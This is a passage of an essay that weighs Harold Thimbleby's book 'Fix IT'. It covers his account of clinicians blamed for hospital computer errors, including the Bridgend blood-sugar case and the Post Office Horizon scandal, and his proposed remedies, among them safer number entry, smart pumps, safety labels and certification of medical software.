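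Thimbleby goes slightly too far when he says that the data had no value even for a disciplinary hearing. A reading is more likely to be missing if the nurse never did the test than if she did, so a missing reading is some evidence that she didn't. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the system lost genuine readings, which nobody knew and the panel had no way of finding out. Nine missing readings aren't necessarily nine separate pieces of evidence either, because one failed upload could have lost them all. The lower standard of proof at a disciplinary hearing doesn't solve either problem.

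The health board also commissioned Angela Hopkins to review the blood-sugar investigations, which she did between June and September 2016. The board published her review in 2017 as an exercise in "establishing lessons learned". The reviews that followed the prosecution did not reassure Thimbleby. He complains that internal ones dismissed the problem because the hospital had since moved to a wireless system. In his view, the problem was that nobody had looked at the data for years, not the network. More than 20% of the database entries carried an error flag, and some nurses had entered a patient's ID as "MALE" or "FEMALE".

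### The argument against blame

Thimbleby argues against blaming clinicians, starting with how hospitals benefit from it. Removing the "bad nurse" seems to solve the problem, and the hospital doesn't have to pay to investigate its computers or worry that they are unreliable. The computer's own records may help convict the nurse, as a pump's log could after a key bounce, and she could go to prison, as Olivia Saldaña did in Panama.

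His second argument, which comes from James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model, is that if anyone in the same position could have made the same mistake, the fault lies in the system and not in the person. The National Health Service uses this idea in its guide to fair treatment of staff. Its "substitution test" asks whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing. When 70 nurses appear to have done something wrong, Thimbleby thinks a common cause is much more likely than 70 dishonest nurses. He suspects the hospital missed this because it found the nurses one at a time, so each new suspect seemed less surprising.

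This argument is convincing about double scanning, which a quarter of the staff IDs had been used for, but less so about invented readings. The common cause could be a ward where nurses learned from each other that tests didn't matter, rather than a computer, and the judge said that Natalie Jones had followed "the example set by her more senior colleagues". Bad management may explain such a culture, but a false entry is still not a slip. One criterion in the health service's guide is whether the person knowingly departed from a workable procedure, and somebody who writes down the result of a test that never happened has done so. Thimbleby concedes that some of the 70 may have been negligent.

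The term "use error" is helpful here because it has limits. A nurse who types 28.8 instead of 1.2 is trying to give the right dose. A better pump could stop her, and punishing her wouldn't improve the next nurse's arithmetic. A nurse who invents a reading knows that it is false, so punishment might deter others. Design could still help, because nobody could have invented readings if they could enter the notes only from a meter. Thimbleby is right, though, that nobody would have noticed the discrepancies in a paperless hospital.

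In other cases it's harder to tell who or what was at fault. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a doctor, was convicted of manslaughter after a child in her care died of sepsis. The hospital's computers had been down for four hours, which delayed the blood test results. Thimbleby asks whether the programmer was partly responsible. Perhaps the programmer was, but the delay doesn't show how well she treated the child with the information she had. In another case a nurse, Lisa Sparrow, gave a patient 100 mL of a drug instead of 10 mL. The court heard that no fault had been found in the pump, yet the hospital replaced all its pumps with "safer ones". Thimbleby infers that the old pumps were part of the problem. His suspicion is reasonable, though a hospital might well buy new pumps after an accident whatever the cause.

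### Kimberly Hiatt

*Fix IT* describes what blame can do to clinicians who admit their errors. Kimberly Hiatt, a critical care nurse in Seattle, gave a baby ten times the intended dose of calcium chloride in 2010 and reported the error herself. Her hospital had her escorted from the building and put her on leave. She later faced an investigation and a fine, and she killed herself in 2011.

Thimbleby calls this a calculation error, but its cause is unknown, so her case can't be counted as an example of bad software. It still shows how much a clinician can suffer after an error, though no one can say exactly how far the punishment contributed to her death. Doctors call such a clinician a "second victim", a term the physician Albert Wu introduced in 2000. Some bereaved relatives dislike it, because it can make preventable harm sound like bad luck.

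Thimbleby argues more broadly that punishment teaches staff to keep quiet. After his father died, the doctor's computer report predicted a full recovery. Thimbleby writes that if the doctor had been honest, he might have been treated like Hiatt. This is plausible, but two or three stories can't show how many reports hospitals lose through fear. The anaesthetist also kept quiet about a crashed ventilator, but saw no reason to report it and seems to have been unconcerned rather than afraid. The argument is also strongest for honest mistakes, since someone who has deliberately falsified a record is unlikely to report it under any policy.

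### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The best-known British example of people being blamed for a computer's errors comes from the Post Office. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the system could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of the convictions.

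The Horizon case closely resembles Bridgend in some ways. In both, investigators took many similar discrepancies as evidence that many people were dishonest, and the supplier's staff were able to change the data. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to things they hadn't done, which is a good reason not to treat a guilty plea as proof that a computer was right. But the High Court identified bugs in Horizon that could produce the losses, whereas nobody traced any of the missing Bridgend readings to a particular fault.

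English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, the side relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed that rule. Thimbleby calls the presumption absurd. He quotes the barrister Stephen Mason, who finds it hypocritical that lawyers routinely write contracts making customers accept that software contains errors, while the courts assume it doesn't.

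A defendant can challenge the presumption, but needs to know what to look for. Cahill and Pugh had an expert who asked about the rejected data, but the crucial folder still went unnoticed until the trial had begun. Philippa Brown, a children's nurse in London accused of taking drugs from computerised cabinets, also needed a lawyer who could find mistakes in the cabinets' reports. The case collapsed when prosecution witnesses couldn't explain the mistakes, according to *Tom Wainwright secures acquittal for nurse accused of stealing drugs*, published by her barrister's chambers, Garden Court Chambers.

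The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it in criminal cases, largely because of Horizon. Any reform in force by the end of 2026 would be very new. Restoring the old rule might require prosecutors to prove the reliability of every text message and till receipt. A narrower rule could require them to disclose error logs, rejected data and a record of who had changed what. At Bridgend, that would have revealed the reject folder and Reece's missing notes before the trial began.

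## What remedies does Thimbleby propose, and would they work?

Thimbleby often explains good design with the example of a cash machine. If the machine paid out first, some people would take the money and walk away without their card. So it returns the card first and holds the cash until the customer has taken the card. Nobody leaves without the cash, because that is what they came for. Thimbleby points out that this redesign removed a common error without retraining anybody. He doesn't expect retraining to achieve much in the NHS, which is the UK's largest employer.

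This design works because every customer wants the same thing. Infusion pumps are harder to design this way because a rate that would kill one patient may be right for another.

### Blocking mistyped numbers

Some entries are wrong for every patient, such as a number with two decimal points. In *Reducing number entry errors*, Thimbleby and Cairns (2010) compared how ten systems handled 1.2.3 and found nine different results. One infusion pump turned it into 1.3 and another into 1.2. A calculator for kidney function made it 123, and a spreadsheet made it a date.

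They designed an alternative that checks the entry after every key press:

1. If the entry can't become a proper number, as with two decimal points, the device beeps, the screen turns red and the user has to delete the mistake.
2. If the entry is incomplete, such as "0.", the device shows a "continue" symbol and treats any attempt to finish there as an error.
3. If the entry is a proper number, the user can confirm it.

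The rules for writing numbers properly come mostly from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, the American counterpart of ISMP Canada. It warns against writing 1.0 mg or .5 mg, because anyone who misses the decimal point will read 10 mg or 5 mg.

Nobody had good data on how often people mistype numbers on medical devices, because the logs don't record which keys the user pressed, so Thimbleby and Cairns simulated the typing. They thought a user would probably hit the wrong key between 1% and 5% of the time. Some of these slips enter a wrong digit, while others end the number early, because many devices treat almost any non-digit key as the end of the entry. They guessed that early endings were between half and ten times as common as wrong digits.

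One of their programs calculated the result of every possible slip in entering each number from 0.01 to 99.99. It counted the out-by-ten errors, where the final number is at least ten times too large or too small. With a 1% chance of hitting the wrong key, the new design blocked 33% of these errors if early endings were rare and 53% if they were common. In two other programs, which used different methods, the new design also blocked about half of these errors.

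Raising the chance of pressing a wrong key hardly changed the result. The claim that better design can halve out-by-ten errors therefore depends mainly on how many slips end a number early, which nobody had measured. The simulation also treats every number as equally likely, but some numbers are more common than others in real prescriptions.

A bigger limitation is that the design blocks only malformed numbers. Thimbleby and Cairns describe a patient who died after an Alaris pump ran at 68 mL per hour instead of 6.8. Its decimal point key needed a harder press than the digit keys, so the nurse may have pressed it without effect. The new design would have accepted 68 because it is a well-formed number, although the design's larger decimal point might have made the mistake easier to see. It would also have accepted 28.8, the rate that killed Denise Melanson.

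Thimbleby, Oladimeji and Cairns (2015), in *Unreliable numbers*, looked at what happens when people try to correct their slips. Suppose someone entering 0.5 presses the decimal point twice. Many devices ignore the second press, so if the user then presses delete to remove the extra point, the device removes the only one. Pressing 5 then gives 5 instead of 0.5, so the attempt to correct the slip has made the number ten times too large.

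The researchers simulated 100 million entries on each of eight designs, four of them common in commercial products. On two of the commercial designs, even simulated users who tried to correct every slip ended up with some wrong numbers. A design with no delete key, only a key to start again, was safer than either. This result is more convincing than the halving, because it doesn't depend on a guess about how often people make particular slips. A buyer could also check for the fault in a few seconds.

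Catching some errors makes extra work for users. One of the new designs catches key bounce by making users retype any number with a repeated digit. It would have caught the oxytocin pump's 366, but a nurse who wanted 100 would have to enter it twice. Thimbleby and Cairns also acknowledged that a beep might embarrass users into making more mistakes, or that users might find risky ways around the check.

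Neither study involved nurses or patients, and the safest designs relied on generous assumptions. One design rejected any number more than five times too large or too small. A simulation can check this against the right number, but on a ward someone has to give the pump a sensible range for each drug.

"Smart" pumps work this way. The hospital loads them with a drug library, which sets a range of doses for each drug. A soft limit produces a warning that staff can override, and a hard limit makes them enter a different dose. These pumps are now widely used, so hospitals have adopted this remedy more fully than most of the others. The evidence that it works is thin. *Procurement, usability and adoption of ‘smart’ infusion pumps*, a report completed in 2020 by the predecessor of the safety investigator HSSIB, found too little evidence to tell whether the pumps reduce medication errors.

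The investigation began with three overdoses of the painkiller fentanyl at one hospital trust in November 2018. In one, a doctor tried to give 25 micrograms, but the pump gave about 600, emptying the syringe. In all three cases someone had entered the wrong concentration, so the pump calculated the wrong dose and checked that incorrect figure against its limits. Staff noticed quickly and none of the patients came to serious harm. Dose limits probably stop some errors, including ones like Melanson's, but they depend on people entering other numbers correctly.

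### Testing with the people who will use it

The usability standard for medical devices, IEC 62366, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, test the device with users in realistic situations, and plan to redesign it as they learn. According to the bookseller Wisepress, *Fix IT* has chapters on user-centred design and on iterative design (repeated rounds of testing and redesign). The two-hour Melanson test showed that such testing needn't take long.

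Such tests can miss rare errors, however, as Thimbleby's own research shows. He and Cairns used simulations partly because keying slips are too rare for ordinary user studies to measure. They remarked that more than 30 years of these studies had not revealed the number-entry problems they found. A test in which six nurses set up ten infusions each will soon expose a confusing label that misleads one nurse in five, but it will probably not include a slip that happens once in a thousand entries. Manufacturers therefore need both user tests and simulations.

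Testing can also reveal a real problem that people then solve badly. Before the fentanyl overdoses, the trust's pharmacist had set one standard concentration for all three critical care units. During user testing, two senior nurses noticed that one unit used a different concentration, so the trust abandoned the standard. Staff then had to enter the concentration themselves, which wasn't how they usually set up a pump. The trust put the pumps into use without controlling the risk this created. Cases like this are a good reason to test repeatedly, as Thimbleby insists.

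Who takes part also matters. The manufacturer had assumed that doctors prescribe drugs and nurses give them, so it designed its training for nurses, but doctors gave all three overdoses.

Despite the standard, good design is still far from routine. Public Policy Projects' *Patient Safety in the Digital NHS*, based on discussions with health leaders and industry in late 2024, concluded that NHS technology often doesn't meet its users' needs adequately. It recommended that NHS England write user-centred design into its purchasing specifications. Oracle Health, which sells patient record systems, helped to fund the discussions, so the criticism didn't come only from the industry's opponents.

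### A safety label like a tyre's

Thimbleby wants medical devices to carry labels like those on tyres sold in the European Union, which grade stopping distance, noise and fuel efficiency. The EU made these differences visible so that manufacturers would compete on them, without telling them how to make better tyres. Thimbleby suggests keeping the label on a device for its whole life so that patients see it too. He offers labelling partly as a cure for cat thinking, because a buyer who won't work through a technical comparison can still read a letter grade.

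Thimbleby's evidence is that fridges and freezers improved so much under energy labels that the EU had to add grades above A. But the EU also banned the least efficient appliances, so the labels weren't the only cause.

Thimbleby admits a pump is harder to grade than a tyre. Everyone agrees a car should stop before it hits something, and engineers can measure its stopping distance. Healthcare has no agreed equivalent, so he says researchers would have to develop the measurements along with the labels. An easy measurement could be misleading. Certification of smart pumps mostly tests whether they deliver a drug accurately at the rate the user sets, so a pump that accurately delivered a lethal dose would pass.

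The safety of a device also depends on the hospital. The fentanyl pumps would have deserved a better grade in a trust with one standard concentration than in the trust that abandoned that standard. A factory label could not show this difference. A narrower label might be workable. It could cover whether the delete key works, whether the device rejects numbers with two decimal points and whether it shows how long an infusion will last. The simulations in *Unreliable numbers* could supply part of the score, since Thimbleby and colleagues designed them partly to help hospitals compare products.

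Hospitals might not take much notice. HSSIB's predecessor read the business cases that four trusts had written for buying smart pumps. They were mainly about the cost of maintaining old pumps and the advantages of having one model throughout the hospital. Safety features were an afterthought or weren't mentioned. Trusts that did mention safety typically repeated manufacturers' claims, which often had no independent verification. Staff who tried out the pumps compared features such as battery life and how much text fitted on the screen, but not how the dose limits worked.

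This supports Thimbleby's view that hospitals lack good information about safety, but it doesn't sound much like cat thinking, because the trusts were replacing ageing equipment and watching the cost, not falling for a gadget. Such a buyer might ignore a safety grade if the grade B pump was cheaper. Labels would work better if purchasing rules also set a minimum grade.

No such scheme seems to be in use for hospital software at the end of 2026. Some organisations guide patients towards credible health apps, but Public Policy Projects doesn't consider this a substitute for regulation, because many apps fail to meet safety standards.

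### Qualified programmers and certified systems

In 2024 Harold and Prue Thimbleby called on the government to make sure that medical systems are built by qualified developers and certified. They cite the Medical Act of 1858, which created a register of doctors. The Act's aim, as quoted by Swansea University, was that patients "should be enabled to distinguish qualified from unqualified practitioners". Thimbleby says the public now needs the same protection from "quack computer systems".

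The 1858 Act is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because it didn't stop unqualified people from treating patients as long as they didn't pretend to be on the register. It worked more like one of Thimbleby's labels than like a licence to practise. A voluntary register of medical programmers would be a modest and fairly cheap step. Banning everyone else from writing medical software would be much more drastic, and the Act isn't a precedent for it.

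Thimbleby's comparison with air traffic control also weakens his case for licensing developers. The technicians who specify, test and maintain air traffic systems must prove their competence, but Thimbleby notes that the software's developers don't have to. If flying became safe without licensed developers, licensing may not be the most important thing for hospitals to copy.

General programming skill does not prevent the faults he worries about either. Thimbleby and Cairns (2017), in *Interactive numerals*, found number-entry bugs in the latest Apple and Google calculators, including one that could turn −3 into 3. They noted that even systems by "the world’s leading programmers" had such problems. To make much difference, a qualification would have to cover number entry, human error and clinical work. It would also be hard to decide who needs one, since a large team may build a system partly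 from code that other companies wrote for other purposes.

Certifying the product avoids some of these difficulties, and England already has something close to it. The NHS introduced two clinical safety standards in 2009, five years before Thimbleby wrote that healthcare IT had no review process like the one for drugs. He was right that nothing was as rigorous as a drug trial. One standard, DCB0129, requires manufacturers of health IT to manage clinical risks, document what they have done and appoint a clinical safety officer. The other, DCB0160, requires hospitals and other care organisations to assess the risks of using the product in their own setting.

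Both standards involve a safety case, an idea that began in the nuclear industry. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a technology is acceptably safe in a particular clinical setting. Following a list of technical rules isn't enough. Safety cases suit hospital software well because the same product can be safe on one ward and dangerous on another. But a safety case can be long and still be weak, so somebody competent has to read it.

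The standards have had less effect than they should. The smart-pump investigation found that manufacturers and hospitals both assumed the standards didn't apply to these pumps, although the drug libraries run on hospital computers. The standards' legal force is also confusing. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than having to comply. The law has allowed binding standards for health and care bodies since July 2025 and for IT suppliers since February 2026, but the existing standards remain under the weaker duty until NHS England revises them.

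NHS England consulted on that revision from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It had already held 11 focus groups, whose participants included manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All 11 groups supported mandatory requirements and thought current enforcement was inadequate. Manufacturers can evidently tolerate the idea of compulsory safety work, though established companies may also like rules that are expensive for newcomers.

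Updates are a harder problem for certification than cost. Suppliers used to design, build and deliver a system in one long sequence, but many now release small changes continuously. A certificate for the version a hospital bought in March may be of little use by June. Recertifying the system after every update might catch changes like the one that led to Lisa Norris's overdose, but it would delay urgent repairs.

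The focus groups favoured stricter requirements for riskier products. The same principle could apply to updates, with a full review required for a change to a dose calculation but not for a new colour scheme. Someone would still have to check that the new colours didn't hide a warning. Public Policy Projects wants hospitals to repeat their safety assessments after a system goes into use, and reports that they rarely do so.

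Medical devices, including some software, come under a separate law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Manufacturers must show that their products comply, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the rules. AI has exposed gaps in both systems, and NHS England accepts that its two standards don't deal with AI adequately. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026). The government also launched the third phase of the AI Airlock, the MHRA's scheme for testing AI devices under supervision, and introduced monitoring of AI devices throughout their lives. For software that keeps changing, continuous monitoring makes more sense than a single certificate. It is also close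 to what Thimbleby asks for, although England still doesn't seem to require a qualification for the people who write the programs.

### Cars, aircraft and work that goes well

Thimbleby uses the car industry as his main example of one that became safer by changing its products. Cars must pass safety checks before sale and every year afterwards, and after an accident the owner usually has to prove that the car was roadworthy. He complains that hospital computers are not subject to comparable requirements.

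Car makers didn't volunteer for this. O'Shea (2020), in *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore*, credits Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* with helping to turn American opinion towards regulation. Congress passed safety rules and created a regulator. The Long and Short's *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety* says that deaths had fallen considerably by 1980 and that the rules had forced manufacturers to innovate. Annual road deaths actually rose, from about 47,000 in 1965 to about 51,000 in 1980, but Americans were driving far more by then, and deaths per mile fell by more than a third. Regulation deserves some of the credit, which is encouraging for Thimbleby, but the car rules dealt with hazards that engineers could reproduce by crashing a car into a wall.

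On aviation, Thimbleby quotes the American doctor Don Berwick, who said that flying "didn’t get safer by exhorting pilots to please not crash". It got safer because designers made aircraft and air travel systems that helped pilots succeed. But a plane crash is obvious, while a fatal error in a hospital can be hard to detect because the patient was already ill. Thimbleby notes that if an error contributes to the death of someone with cancer, the records will probably list cancer as the cause. Hospitals also combine equipment from many manufacturers and write their own drug libraries, so no single company is responsible for the whole system the way an aircraft maker is responsible for a cockpit.

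England has copied one part of aviation safety with the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which looks for causes rather than people to blame. The government had planned to abolish HSSIB and give its work to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates healthcare providers, but dropped the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). That was good for Thimbleby's cause because staff are likely to speak more freely to an investigator who can't also penalise their hospital.

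*Fix IT* also has a chapter on "Safety Two", the idea that organisations should study how work usually goes well, not just the rare occasions when it goes badly. Someone studying ordinary work on the wards at Bridgend might have noticed the nurses' double scanning long before the trial.

Thimbleby warns that when staff find a way round a fault, managers assume the system works. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) offers an alternative to Safety Two. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, attributes much of the fall in aviation accidents to a method that treats safety as a property of the whole system, and argues that healthcare should adopt it. A ward can use both approaches. Watching nurses can reveal the double scanning, and someone then has to redesign the barcodes, the meter and the database so that nurses no longer need to scan twice.

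Smart pumps could make this kind of learning much easier, because their logs record every dose the limits blocked and every warning staff overrode. HSSIB found that hospitals often looked at these logs only after a patient was harmed, whereas other safety-critical industries often require such analysis. It recommended a common format for the logs so that researchers could find out whether the pumps prevent errors.
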